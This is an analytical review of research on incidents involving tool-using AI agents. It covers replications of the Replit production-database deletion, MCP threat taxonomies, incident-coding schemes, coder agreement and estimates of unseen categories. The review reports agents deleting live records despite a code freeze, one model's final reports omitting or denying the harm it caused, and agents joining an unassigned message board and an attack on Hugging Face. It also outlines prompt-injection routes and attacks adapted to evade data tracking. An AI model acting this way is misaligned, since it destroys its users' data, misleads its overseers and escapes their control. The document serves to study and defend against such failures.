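A "confirmed" record matched its source, but the source could still be wrong. Wang and colleagues ranked sources when they chose incidents to rebuild, putting a company's own postmortem first, followed by a vendor's confirmation, a security advisory, a researcher's disclosure, the victim's account and finally news coverage alone. That order makes sense for technical detail, but companies can be wrong or evasive. AWS's first statement about the Amazon Q extension would have ranked high, yet AWS had to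 correct it two days later. For Replit, Wang and colleagues cite Masad's post and the AI Incident Database, but no postmortem.

It is also hard to know how many mistakes the checking agents made. Wang and colleagues say that each agent's judgement is independently checked, but for this step they cite only the 76 corrections and two contradictions that the agents themselves found. A person reviewed cases in which no agent could confirm a source, but apparently nobody would have noticed if an agent had wrongly confirmed a report.

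### Rebuilding an incident with and without its hazard

Of the 244 verified incidents, 199 were eligible for rebuilding, mainly because an action the agent chose had caused the harm. Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 of these, at an average cost of $3.28 each. They favoured incidents with strong evidence and covered every combination of setting and cause in their collection, so the 96 are not a random sample.

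They treat each report as a causal claim with five parts: a task, an environment, a hazard in that environment, an action and a harm. In the Replit replication, the task is to fix a broken search for executives in a demo application, and the environment is a software project under a code freeze. The hazard is a set of tests that uses the production database. The action is running the tests, and the harm is the loss of production records.

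Programmers normally run tests after fixing a bug. Here, the tests begin by recreating the table of executives, which erases all 1,206 records. An agent could work out the danger by reading the project's documentation, which states that testing and production share a database.

Wang and colleagues then built a matched control, a second copy in which the tests use a temporary database. The agent has the same task, the same freeze and the same reason to run the tests, but running them erases nothing important. They run a model many times in both copies and estimate the effect of the hazard:

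effect = Pr[harm with the hazard] − Pr[harm without it]

The experimenters decide which copy has the hazard, which is a big advantage over comparing real companies. A company that shares one database between testing and production may be careless in other ways too, and a comparison of incident records couldn't easily separate the effects of the shared database from those of the carelessness. For example, across all the replications, the OpenAI model GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with a hazard and in 1 of 549 control sessions, so the estimated effect of the hazard is just under 18 percentage points.

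The low figure for the controls is partly by design, because Wang and colleagues accept a replication only if even reckless behaviour causes no harm in the control. They check this with scripts before the models run. In the Replit control, for example, running the tests cannot erase production records. The rate at which models took the dangerous step when the hazard was present is therefore more informative. The controls are still useful because they can expose a task that causes harm by itself. Some harm occurred in the controls of six replications, mostly in two about shopping.

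A valid replication must also let a model reach the hazard, and its two copies must differ only in the hazard. These conditions make the estimate correct for the replication itself. For the estimate to apply to the original incident, an agent doing the task normally must also come across the hazard, and every element must come from the report or its primary sources. Where these sources leave gaps, the builders use neutral defaults, and they may not add pressure or hints.

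### How often the harm recurred

The main runs used five current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, usually with three sessions per model in each condition. The models caused harm in 18 to 33 per cent of the sessions with the hazard and in at most 1 per cent of the control sessions. Ordinary code checked for harm by inspecting files, database records, payments and sent mail. Checking these records was wise because Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of its 136 harmful sessions.

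Wang and colleagues also report that they reproduced the harm in 89 per cent of the 108 replications. The standard for this is low, since one harmful session with any model is enough. In the main runs, 57 replications (53 per cent) met it. Another 39 met it later, after agents read the transcripts of failed replications and either tried older or weaker models or changed the replication and ran it again.

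| Outcome | Replications |
|---|---|
| Harm in the main runs, with a statistically significant difference from the control | 32 |
| Harm in the main runs, but not enough for a significant difference | 23 |
| Harm in the main runs, but no completed control | 2 |
| Harm only later, with older or weaker models and no other change | 23 |
| Harm only in later rounds, after changes such as more turns or added product details | 16 |
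| No harm | 12 |

The later process continued until a model caused harm or no permissible change remained, so it could only raise the total. In 11 cases, the replication needed a product detail that the report had left out, and eight of these then produced harm. One such detail was that the product's interface automatically loads images, as in EchoLeak. Adding it is reasonable, and the controls received the same changes, but the replication then tests a fuller explanation than the one in the public report.

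The first row gives the strongest support for a named cause, and it covers 30 per cent of the replications. The 23 cases that only older or weaker models reproduced show that the mistake was possible, but they are poor evidence that current models would make it.

In the Replit replication, current models erased the production records in about half of the sessions with the hazard and in none of the 15 control sessions. The rate differed widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna erased the records in none of its six main sessions and none of 60 further ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol erased them in none of three sessions, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one of three. The other two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, therefore probably account for most of the deletions.

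Wang and colleagues also tested two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both asked for permission because of the freeze, and neither deleted anything in three sessions. At least in this replication, a shared database was a serious hazard with some models and had no measurable effect with others.

The rates will also go out of date. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12 per cent of incident sessions across 63 replications, compared with 15 to 35 per cent for the five older models on the same replications. It might have done better or worse on the rest, which are missing because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in 30 replications and a set-up error excluded 15 more.

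### Why the agents took the harmful step

A shared database explains how an agent could delete live records, but not why it ran the command. To investigate why agents take harmful steps, Wang and colleagues took 208 harmful sessions, went back to the moment before the harmful step, and had the same model choose again five times with a single edit to its context.

Removing the task's request for the harmful step, or the pressure to take it, at least halved the harm in 63 sessions. In 53 sessions, a warning had the same effect whether it came early or late, which suggests that the agent had not seen the hazard. Some sessions had several causes, and in 90 of the 208 no cause met the standard. In 42 of those 90, the agent usually repeated the harmful step even when a warning came just before it.

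They also reran whole sessions of the replications that had caused the most harm, adding a note after each tool output. For Replit, the note warned that the tests would drop the production database. Such notes reduced harm to one of 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62 per cent of sessions for the other models. With an irrelevant note of the same length, harm still occurred in 83 to 98 per cent of sessions. This is much better evidence about causes than an agent's own explanation, because anyone with the replication can check whether a warning prevents the same mistake, while nobody can check the Replit agent's claim that it "panicked".

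The method can also test remedies. None of the five models caused harm when a simulated user had to approve important actions. But GPT-5.6-luna completed only seven of 27 tasks, perhaps because it was waiting for approval or the user had refused a necessary step. Software that tracked where data came from also prevented all harm in the ordinary tests, but two models still caused harm when Wang and colleagues adapted the attacks to evade the tracking.

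### What a replication can say about the original

Wang and colleagues showed that a shared database can lead an agent to erase live records during ordinary work. This makes the explanation for the Replit deletion more believable but doesn't prove it. According to heise, Lemkin was apparently using Claude 4 Sonnet, which was not one of the five models they tested. The replication also lacks the earlier conversation, which may have influenced the agent's actions.

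The replication also differs in how the records are erased. Its agent erases them by running tests, whereas Replit's agent wrote that it had run a database push command. Running tests is a plausible substitute, since The Register reports that Lemkin later found Replit could not guarantee that a test would run without deleting a database. Because both actions depend on the shared database to do their damage, the replication supports recording that database as a cause, but not recording that a test run deleted Lemkin's data.

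A failed replication is even harder to interpret. EchoLeak was among the 12 that never produced harm, because the model in the final attempts labeled the injected requests as attacks and refused them. Yet Aim Labs had made the attack work against Microsoft's product, so the failure shows only that the rebuilt version did not work on the models Wang and colleagues tried.

They also failed to reproduce a cloud version of an outage that press reports attribute to Amazon's Kiro coding agent, but that Amazon attributes to misconfigured access controls. The failed replication can't settle that dispute, because the public reports describe the harmful command but little of what led up to it.

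Some replications cover only one step of an incident. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a test of hacking skills exchanged messages on a board that nobody had assigned to them, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. To test how the messaging began, Wang and colleagues gave 70 agents a task that half could not finish because another agent had their key. When a line in a configuration file listed a message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key asked for help there. When that line listed a read-only mirror instead, none of the 70 agents posted. This is good evidence that an available channel can start such messaging, but it does not explain how OpenAI's agents left their isolated environment, which Wang and colleagues could not rebuild offline.

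### Relying on language models to study language models

Language models did most of the work in ROGUE-AI. They found, checked and labelled the reports, built and reviewed the replications, and diagnosed the failures. If the models share a blind spot, using one to review another's work may not reveal it.

The best safeguard is the use of code, rather than a model, to decide whether harm had occurred. A reviewing model might accept an agent's false claim that the records are safe, but counting the records will show whether they are gone. Wang and colleagues ran 15 replications another 30 times with GPT-5.6-luna, and each that had caused harm did so again, while the others still caused none. But a replication can give consistent results and still misrepresent the original incident.

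That makes the review of the builds important. In a trial with 26 builds, the reviews and automatic checks rejected all eight faulty ones, but also 11 of the 18 sound ones. Rejecting too many builds wastes money but does little damage to the findings. However, the trial included only eight faulty builds, and another language model had classified them as faulty.

In a separate test, the fidelity check missed 14 of 80 sentences that Wang and colleagues had added to builds with no basis in the report. Four finished replications also contained a sentence about scoring or a deadline that was not in their reports, although removing it made almost no difference to the harm. Seven other replications that caused harm had no control that differed only in the hazard. Two of the statistically supported replications used a malicious mail server that copied every message, much as postmark-mcp did. Any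 email the agent sent counted as harm, so these two results reflect the server's behavior more than the model's decisions.

The most revealing check had a second builder, GPT-5.6-sol, rebuild 11 incidents from their records without seeing the first versions. Overall harm rates were very similar, at 11 of 30 sessions for the new versions and 11 of 33 for the old. But only six of the 11 incidents had the same result, recurrence or no recurrence, in both versions. Chance may explain some of the differences, since each version was run for only about three sessions, but the builders' choices probably mattered too. The overall rates are therefore more trustworthy than the result for any one incident, which is what someone classifying a particular report would want to use.

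## Drawing up threat categories from incidents

Analysts who have checked what happened at Replit or Cline still need categories for those events. Some researchers list every attack they can think of and remove those that nobody is known to have carried out. Others define their categories first, then look for a case for each. Researchers can also collect incidents first and look for patterns in them. Researchers who use these methods all describe their categories as grounded in real events, but they rely on the events to very different degrees.

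### Filtering a list of possible attacks

In *MCP-38*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) list 38 threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol. They developed the list in four phases and used incidents only in the third.

They first divided an MCP system into four parts: the user's approval prompts, the client, the messages that pass between programs, and the server. For each part, they asked what an attacker could "control, inject, forge, or exhaust" and what would follow. For the server, one answer was a poisoned tool description, like the one in the parcel-tracking example that told Dana's assistant to forward customers' emails.

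Next, they compared these candidates with earlier research on MCP and with existing lists, including two by OWASP, a software security non-profit. A candidate got its own number if those lists missed it or described it too loosely. They merged candidates that shared a cause and a point of attack, and split those that worked differently or needed different remedies.

In the third phase, which they call "real-world incident synthesis", they kept a candidate threat only if there was documented evidence that someone had carried it out successfully, in a laboratory or in production. They accepted CVE entries, security advisories, researchers' proofs of concept, and reports of poisoned tools in public registries of MCP servers. Finally, they sorted the remaining threats into five groups by the kind of remedy each needs, such as checking tool descriptions or monitoring how data moves between tools.

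Shen and colleagues do not say how many candidates they started with or how many their filter removed, and they do not name any of the removed ones.

The filter also seems to have been applied more loosely than described. Four of the 38 threats have only OWASP lists as primary sources: badly designed approval prompts, approval fatigue, interception of messages, and using tool lists to scout out a target. OWASP's lists name risks, so citing one doesn't show that anybody has carried out the attack. Shen and colleagues may have had other evidence, and the interception of unencrypted messages is hardly speculative, but their own rule required a case for each of the four. For a weakness in how programs on the same computer exchange messages, they cite Anthropic's security guidance and a vulnerability from 2007, seventeen years before MCP existed.

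One well-documented case can justify a threat category if it meets the category's definition, because it shows that such an attack works on at least one system. One paper defines command injection as unchecked output from a language model reaching a tool that runs shell commands, and cites CVE-2025-6514 as confirmation. That vulnerability let a malicious server supply a crafted web address during login setup, and the client program mcp-remote would run part of the address as a command. The command came from the server, not from a model's output, so the case doesn't fit the definition. The paper also cites this vulnerability for sandbox escape, in which a program breaks out of the restricted space it runs in, but its scenario simply adds that the attacker "escapes any sandboxing" after running the command.

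They also present the GitHub demonstration as a real attack, writing that attackers planted malicious files in public repositories in early 2025 and that this confirmed indirect prompt injection "in production". Invariant Labs ran that attack as a demonstration, with no known victim. Two of their other categories, on data theft through tool outputs and on harmful chains of harmless tools, rest partly on the same case. All three categories would stay on the list if the error were corrected, because the filter accepts laboratory evidence. But someone using the list to judge what criminals actually do would count the demonstration as a real attack in all three.

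Shen and colleagues chose four kinds of evidence to avoid relying too heavily on any one. That is sensible for the list as a whole, but a candidate threat needed only one kind of evidence to stay on the list. One blog post from the software company Docker is a primary source for nine of the 38 threats.

The filter deliberately discards untried threats. Shen and colleagues say this keeps the list to "actionable, real-world risks rather than purely speculative vulnerabilities". Accepting laboratory evidence softens the effect, but a new protocol feature has no history of attacks, even in a laboratory. The filter therefore removes threats to new features when their designers could fix them most easily. Publishing the dropped threats in a separate list, marked as having no known execution, would solve this with little extra work.

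Entries can also go out of date. One of the 38 threats is session hijacking. The July 2026 version of MCP dropped the protocol's sessions, so part of that entry now applies only to older versions.

### Finding a case for each category

Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Owner-Harm*, start by asking who gets hurt. They argue that tests of AI agents mostly concern crimes against third parties and neglect harm to the agent's owner, the person or organisation that deploys it, gives it access and answers for its actions. They write U(s) for how good a situation s is for the owner. An agent harms its owner if

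U(s′) < U(s₀)

and at least one of the agent's actions helped to cause the change from s₀, the situation before it acted, to s′, the situation afterwards. The harm is direct if the agent was the immediate cause, and indirect if an attacker manipulated the agent into causing it.

They divide this harm into eight categories, each "grounded in documented incidents". They give what they call a real case for each of four categories, and a "pattern" for each of the other four.

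| Category | Example given | What the example is |
|---|---|---|
| Credential leak | Real case: Slack AI, August 2024 | Demonstration by the security company PromptArmor |
| Privacy exposure | Real case: Microsoft 365 Copilot, January 2024 | Demonstration by the security company Zenity |
| Exfiltration via tools | Real case: Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2024 | Demonstration by the researcher Johann Rehberger |
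| Unauthorised autonomy | Real case: Air Canada's chatbot, February 2024 | Real dispute with no attacker |
| Leak of business secrets | Pattern: Samsung employees pasting source code into ChatGPT, April 2023 | Real event, but people disclosed the code, not an agent |
| Infrastructure exposure | Pattern: AI-written cloud settings that give too much access | No specific event |
| Asset destruction | Pattern: coding agents deleting live directories | No specific event |
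| Hijacking | Pattern: false memories planted in the agent AutoGPT, 2024–2025 | No named attacker or victim |

Judging by Zhang and Jiang's descriptions, none of the four real cases was a criminal attack. In their introduction, they write that Slack AI "could be manipulated" into giving away private tokens. When they define the category, they write that an injected prompt "caused" the assistant to reveal the tokens "to the attacker". They say that the deployer bore the harm in the Slack case and the January Copilot case, but they identify no deployer that lost anything. A demonstration that leaves no real owner worse off doesn't meet their definition of harm, though it shows that such harm is possible.

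Air Canada suffered a consequence because its chatbot promised a customer refund terms that the airline had not authorised. But Zhang and Jiang mention no tool in this case, and a chatbot that only writes text is a weak example of an agent acting without approval. A better example is the March 2026 incident at Meta, where an agent posted to an internal forum without authorisation, which exposed operational data for two hours. Zhang and Jiang describe this incident in their introduction but do not attach it to any category.

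Weak examples make it harder to claim that documented incidents support each category, but the categories themselves don't depend on the examples. The eight categories come from thinking about what an owner can lose, and they would be just as usable if all the examples were fictional. Using the Replit deletion as the example of asset destruction would make that category more convincing without changing its definition.

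Zhang and Jiang also offer experimental evidence for treating harm to owners separately. A safety system they tested caught all 176 harmful scenarios in AgentHarm, which covers crimes such as fraud and harassment, but only 4 of 27 attacks in AgentDojo, which covers prompt injection. A general-purpose language model, asked whether the actions in the same tests were harmful, caught 63 per cent and 59 per cent respectively. They attribute the first system's gap mainly to fixed rules they had written around AgentHarm's tools. The experiment therefore shows a weakness in one defence and gives little reason to think that harm to owners is harder to detect in general.

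### Building categories from 499 incidents

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) draws its categories from 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault, selected from reports in the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. For each incident, the paper records who was harmed, what the harm was and which failures contributed to it. The resulting list has 41 harms and 14 failure modes, which are ways that a system, its makers or its users can cause harm.

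The coders combined two earlier lists of harms and adapted an earlier list of engineering failures, so these existing categories may have determined which harms and failures they identified.

Li and colleagues report only one harm that the earlier literature had missed, the overburdening of places meant for human work. Several magazines, for example, closed their online submission forms because of a flood of AI-generated writing. The earlier lists of harms may have been almost complete, or the coders may have forced unusual events into the categories they already had. To find out, someone would have to give the same reports to coders who had never seen those lists.

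The failure modes changed much more. The earlier list covered engineering failures, but many of the incidents resulted from what people did with the system. Li and colleagues added four use-related failures, which became the largest group, with 301 occurrences, 198 of them malicious use. Coders can evidently notice what a ready-made scheme leaves out when hundreds of records don't fit it. They may find it harder when only one or two records don't fit, which is more likely with tool-connected assistants because few attacks on them are well documented.

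The choice of incidents also limited what the researchers could find. Much of the malicious use involved deepfakes, and none of the 14 failure modes covers a tampered package. The hostile email to Dana's shop most closely matches a lack of robustness against adversarial prompting, which they found 19 times, but a coder could also label it malicious use. Neither label would show that the instructions came from someone other than the assistant's user.

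Li and colleagues acknowledge that their incidents are probably not representative. They suspect that sensational subjects such as deepfakes are over-represented, and that problems companies find during development seldom become public. Their charts omit harms and failure modes that matched no incident, but they sensibly kept these in the full codebook, where later coders can still use them.

One of their coding rules would cause problems in a list of security incidents. When a report did not establish whether harm had occurred, they coded the worst case they could imagine. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have her dog put down, they assumed that the decision was wrong. This is reasonable for mapping what can go wrong. But if the rule were applied to the bug in Asana's MCP server, the list would record that one customer's data reached another, when Maheshwar's account establishes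 only that this was possible.

### Six incidents under one list

Many people who classify incidents will use an existing list instead of drawing up their own. One obvious choice is the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025. Its categories, numbered ASI01 to ASI10, are agent goal hijack, tool misuse and exploitation, identity and privilege abuse, agentic supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure inter-agent communication, cascading failures, human-agent trust exploitation, and rogue agents.

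These names are too loose for sorting records consistently, so Kumar and colleagues wrote down the minimum evidence a record needs for each category. The rules below closely follow theirs for the six categories that matter most here.

| Category | Rule |
|---|---|
| ASI01, agent goal hijack | An attacker's text changed what the agent was trying to do, what it decided or what it did |
| ASI02, tool misuse | The agent used a legitimate tool unsafely but stayed within the privileges it had |
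| ASI03, identity and privilege abuse | Someone or something abused credentials, permissions, or authority inherited from another party |
| ASI04, supply chain | A package, skill, MCP server, update or similar component was hostile or tampered with |
| ASI05, unexpected code execution | Code or commands ran by a route that should not have allowed it |
| ASI06, memory and context poisoning | Corrupted material that the agent had stored or could retrieve affected its later reasoning or planning |

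The next table applies these rules to six incidents. The incidents are a varied selection, so how often a category appears in the table does not reflect how common that threat is.

| Incident | Clearly fits | Fits on some readings |
|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | ASI04 | ASI03, because the server used the sender's own account for the hidden copies |
| Nx packages | ASI03, ASI04, ASI05 | ASI01, although the malware started the assistants itself and had no existing task to hijack |
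| Cline release | ASI03, ASI04 | ASI01 and ASI05, if the attacker got in by prompt injection |
| EchoLeak | ASI01 | ASI02, ASI03 and ASI06 |
| Replit deletion | ASI02 | ASI10, if breaking the freeze made the agent "rogue" |
| Asana bug | None | ASI03 |

The rule for ASI03 causes the most trouble. An assistant that reads a hostile email and then leaks data misuses access inherited from its user, so on a broad reading almost every successful injection of this kind is also ASI03. A narrower rule would require a weakness in how somebody issued, stored or checked a credential or permission. Nx and Cline would keep the label, because attackers obtained tokens that could publish software. EchoLeak and postmark-mcp would lose it, and Asana's bug would gain it, since the server failed to check which customer could see which data. The narrower rule would settle whether ASI03 applies to the three incidents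 where it was in doubt.

ASI06 has a similar problem. The hostile email in EchoLeak was stored in a mailbox until Copilot retrieved it, but so is every other email an assistant reads, so counting stored emails would make the category too broad. The category is more useful if it covers only lasting changes to what an assistant remembers, like the false note about the accountant's address in Dana's assistant.

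Whether ASI02 fits the Replit incident depends on what counts as a privilege. It fits if privileges mean technical access, because the agent had access to the live database. If the user's order to change nothing also limited the agent's privileges, ASI02 does not fit, and a coder might choose "rogue agents", a far more sinister label. The technical reading seems better because anyone with the system's configuration can check it, while people could argue indefinitely about what an instruction covered.

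None of the rules, as written, fits Asana's bug. Nobody had tampered with the server, the assistant did nothing unsafe, and nobody abused a privilege. Coders need a "none of these" option for such events, and if many similar events end up there, the list is probably missing a category. Kumar and colleagues marked 36 records as outside the list's scope, mostly failures of perception or planning in systems without generative AI. They gave every other record at least one OWASP code, so their results can't show how many events fitted the list badly.

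### Entry point, failed safeguard or consequence

Much of the overlap arises because OWASP's categories describe different parts of an incident. A tampered component is one way an attack can start, unexpected code execution happens during the attack, and cascading failures follow.

Shen and colleagues also mix attacks and missing safeguards in their categories. One category is the "rug pull", an attack in which a server becomes malicious after users have approved it. Another is missing integrity verification. A server that passes a security review and later gets a poisoned tool description fits both.

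Coders can avoid this by recording the parts separately, as the following table does for the same six incidents.

| Incident | Entry point | Failed or missing safeguard | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | Installed package | Review of updates | Stolen mail, very likely |
| Nx packages | Pull request title | Cleaning of the title; limits on the script's permissions | Stolen secrets and exposed private code |
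| Cline release | Issue title (inferred) | Separate caches; replacement of the exposed token | Unwanted software on users' machines |
| EchoLeak | Email | Filters for hostile emails and links; restrictions on images | Data theft, in a demonstration only |
| Replit deletion | The user's own task | Enforcement of the freeze; separate test and live databases | Deleted data, later recovered |
| Asana bug | An ordinary request | Separation of customers' data | Possible exposure of data |

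Sorting incidents by entry point puts Nx and Cline together, because both attacks probably began with a title that a stranger could post on GitHub. This grouping helps someone decide which text to treat as hostile, but it hides that a shell ran the Nx title directly, while a language model probably read the Cline title and then ran the commands.

Sorting by consequence puts Nx with postmark-mcp and EchoLeak under data theft. An insurer might prefer this, and the consequence is often the easiest part to establish. Cline's users, for example, could see which program had appeared on their machines, but how the attacker got in is still an inference. But data thefts can need very different remedies, and cleaning pull request titles would not have helped Postmark's customers.

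Sorting by safeguard reveals a similarity that the other two methods don't show. Cline, Replit and Asana each failed to keep something separate: automatic jobs at Cline, databases at Replit, and customers at Asana. This arrangement is the most useful for choosing controls, and Shen and colleagues form their five groups in much the same way, by remedy.

Several safeguards can fail in one incident, and public sources seldom describe how they performed. Kumar and colleagues had that information for only 97 of their 487 records, but could assign 374 to a specific kind of trigger, such as indirect prompt injection or a malicious component. It therefore makes sense to define threat categories mainly by how the attack or failure began, and to record the safeguard and the consequence in separate fields. An analyst can leave the safeguard field blank until there is evidence.

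### One event with several labels

Even with separate fields, some events will fit more than one category. Kumar and colleagues assigned 964 OWASP codes to 451 records, an average of 2.14 each, and gave 350 of the records more than one code. The category totals therefore add up to more than twice the number of records. Kumar and colleagues warn against using these totals to rank risks, and intend the codes for finding records and checking what a set of tests covers.

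The coding method is another reason for caution. A curator had already labelled some records, and a set of written rules then added codes based on other fields. In 175 records, all the codes came from the rules. If two rules depend on the same field, their categories will often appear together, and a reader could mistake this for evidence that attackers combine the two methods.

Multiple labels are still worth having. If the Cline release appeared only under supply chain vulnerabilities, someone studying prompt injection would miss it. Li and colleagues used two labels, hallucination and improper use, for incidents in which people presented AI-invented information in court. They used both because the harm required a false answer and a user who failed to check it, so preventing either would have prevented the harm.

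Counting events also requires one main label for each event and a rule for choosing it. Kumar and colleagues put the dominant code first, which leaves much to the coder's judgement. Wang and colleagues use a more exact rule for root causes. When a report lists several, they choose the one closest to the agent's decision, so they label the deletion of a wrong database "wrong target".

That rule suits events like the Replit deletion, where the agent's choice caused the damage. It works badly for postmark-mcp, where the agent made a sensible choice and the tool's code stole the emails. For Cline, it would point to the sorting assistant's decision to run the planted commands, which is the least certain step. A better rule for security incidents would be to choose the earliest confirmed step the attacker needed. Cline's main label would then be the misuse of a publishing token, with prompt injection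 as a second label marked as inferred.

Some overlap is duplication. Shen and colleagues have separate categories for bypassing human approval and for approval fatigue, but both include users who click "approve" automatically after too many requests. Their rule is to merge candidates with the same cause and point of attack, so at least this case should appear only once.

Such duplication affects the conclusions people draw from a list. Shen and colleagues report that five security tools together cover at most 18 of the 38 categories, and that none covers either of these two. Merging the two would reduce the number of gaps without the tools improving.

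### Measuring whether coders agree

A written rule is useful only if different people apply it similarly. To test this, two coders can label the same incidents without seeing each other's answers. For example, they could decide whether an attacker's text hijacked the agent's goal in each of 20 incidents.

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 8 | 4 | 12 |
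| First coder: no | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 14 of the 20 incidents, so their observed agreement is 0.70. This sounds respectable, but two people who guessed would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two coders, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The first coder said yes to 12 of the 20 incidents (0.60), and the second to 10 (0.50). If their answers were unrelated, they would both say yes 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 of the time and both say no 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20 of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50. Observed agreement was 0.70, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. The coders achieved 40 per cent of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

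When an incident can have several labels, coders can calculate kappa separately for each category by treating it as a yes-or-no question. For rare categories, the result can depend on very few incidents. Suppose two coders each say yes to one of 20 incidents, but choose different ones. They agree on the other 18, or 90 per cent, but chance agreement is 90.5 per cent, so kappa is slightly below zero. The low value correctly reflects their failure to agree on any example of the category, but it rests on just two incidents. Anyone publishing kappa should therefore publish the counts too.

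Small samples also make kappa unstable. In the first example, kappa would rise from 0.40 to 0.49 if the second coder changed one "no" to a "yes" to match the first coder. Most of the publicly well-documented attacks on tool-connected assistants would fit in a table of 20, so a kappa calculated from them would be a rough guide at best.

Wang and colleagues report kappas of 0.65 to 0.88 for the labels in ROGUE-AI, well above the 0.40 in the example. The two labellers were language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and a third model settled their disagreements. One of the researchers agreed with the labels in all 30 cases checked, and a blind recoding gave kappas of 0.68 and 0.70. These results are encouraging, but language models from different companies may share habits learned from similar text, so high agreement between them doesn't establish that people would agree equally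 well.

The three lists are supported by less evidence of this kind. Li and colleagues had a good procedure, in which two coders trained on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently and discussed every disagreement until they reached consensus. They report no kappa, so readers can't tell how often the coders disagreed, but they published the coded incidents, so other people can try the same task. In Zhang and Jiang's study, Zhang labelled all 450 test scenarios alone. They acknowledge this and say some scenarios could plausibly belong to several categories. Shen and colleagues report no test of whether two people would sort the same incidents into the same categories.

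Even perfect agreement between coders would not prove that their labels were right. Two coders who both trusted the word "breach" in a headline would both wrongly conclude that criminals had stolen from Supabase's customers.

When coders disagree, it helps to find out whether they read the rule differently or believed different facts. A clearer definition of privileges would probably settle a disagreement about the Replit incident, but only new evidence could settle whether prompt injection was the entry point in the Cline incident.

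## What a small and selective record can support

Even if coders agree on every label, a record of incidents may be too small or too selective to support the conclusions people want to draw from it. Suppose an analyst sorts 20 verified incidents involving assistants like Dana's into 12 categories. Seven categories have one incident each, two have two each, and three have three each. These numbers are invented, but few analysts would have many more well-documented attacks.

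### Types that 20 incidents can miss

Assume for now that the 20 incidents are a random draw from everything that goes wrong with such assistants, and that no incident makes another more likely. Suppose also that 5 per cent of all incidents start with a hostile calendar entry. Each incident in the record then has a 95 per cent chance of being something else. The chance that all 20 are something else is

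0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

The analyst therefore has a 36 per cent chance of missing a type that makes up one incident in twenty. For a type that makes up one in a hundred, the chance is 82 per cent. The analyst would need 59 incidents to bring the chance of missing the calendar attacks below 5 per cent.

In practice, nobody knows the share of a type that hasn't turned up, but the record contains a clue. The analyst can take out one incident at a time and check whether the other 19 include its category. They do for 13 of the incidents, but not for the seven that are the only ones of their kind. The next incident should be about as hard to anticipate as these were. This is the idea behind the Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

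share of incidents in unseen categories ≈ categories seen once / incidents = 7/20 = 35 per cent

A list of 12 categories can look thorough and still have no place for about a third of future incidents.

To estimate how many categories are missing, the analyst can borrow a method that ecologists use for counting species, the classic Chao1 estimate. Suppose every rare category turns up m times, on average, in a record of this size. If incidents are independent, the number of categories seen once should be about m times the number never seen. The number seen twice should be about m/2 times the number seen once. This record has two categories seen twice and seven seen once, so m/2 is 2/7 and m is 4/7. The number never seen is then 7 divided by 4/7, or about 12. In one step:

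estimated number of categories = 12 + 7²/(2 × 2) ≈ 24

The analyst may have found only 12 of about 24 categories. That is consistent with the estimate that unseen categories account for 35 per cent of incidents, because 12 unseen categories would average about 3 per cent each, and a sample of 20 incidents can easily miss a category that rare. Some categories are probably much rarer than others, in which case more than 12 are missing, so 24 should be treated as a rough minimum.

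The same calculations can be applied to a real collection, the 199 eligible incidents that Wang and colleagues sorted into 38 classes. Each class combines a setting, such as coding, with a root cause. Fourteen classes have one incident and six have two. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident belongs to an unseen class is therefore 14/199, or 7 per cent, and the Chao1 estimate of the total is about 54 classes. Wang and colleagues are therefore right to call their 38 classes a lower bound. The 7 per cent is far lower than the figure for the smaller, invented collection, but it applies only to the kind of incident that their searches can find.

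### How common a category is

Each of the three largest categories in the invented record contains three of the 20 incidents, or 15 per cent. The true share could be quite different, and the 95 per cent Wilson interval gives the range of true shares that fit the count.

To find it, the analyst tries out every possible true share p. In about 95 per cent of random samples of 20, the observed share falls within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/20) of p. The interval contains every p for which 15 per cent is that close:

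|0.15 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/20)

The interval around the observed share of 15 per cent runs from about 5 to 36 per cent. If the true share were 5 per cent, samples would usually come within about 10 percentage points of it, and if it were 36 per cent, within about 21 points. In both cases, 15 per cent is just inside the usual range.

For a category with one incident, the interval runs from about 1 to 24 per cent. It overlaps so much with the interval for a category with three incidents that the analyst can't tell whether the category with three is really more common. Even a category with no incidents could make up as much as 16 per cent of the total. Wang and colleagues use the same formula to interpret replications that never caused harm, and find that 15 sessions without harm are still compatible with a harm rate of about 20 per cent.

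### How real records differ from a random draw

All these calculations assume that incidents are independent, drawn at random, and sorted into settled categories. The table shows how slight changes to the record, by the analyst or the attackers, affect the two estimates of unseen categories.

| Record | Incidents | Categories seen | Good-Turing share unseen | Chao1 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 12 | 35% | 24 |
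| The analyst merges two categories that have one incident each | 20 | 11 | 25% | 15 |
| The analyst splits a category that has two incidents | 20 | 13 | 45% | 54 |
| Other attackers copy two of the one-off attacks, once each | 22 | 12 | 23% | 15 |

One decision to merge or split categories changes the estimated total from 15 to 54, so anyone quoting the estimate should also give the category rules. Copied attacks make the list look more complete, even though they add no information about other types. Researchers make it look less complete, because they look for something new and so produce many one-off cases.

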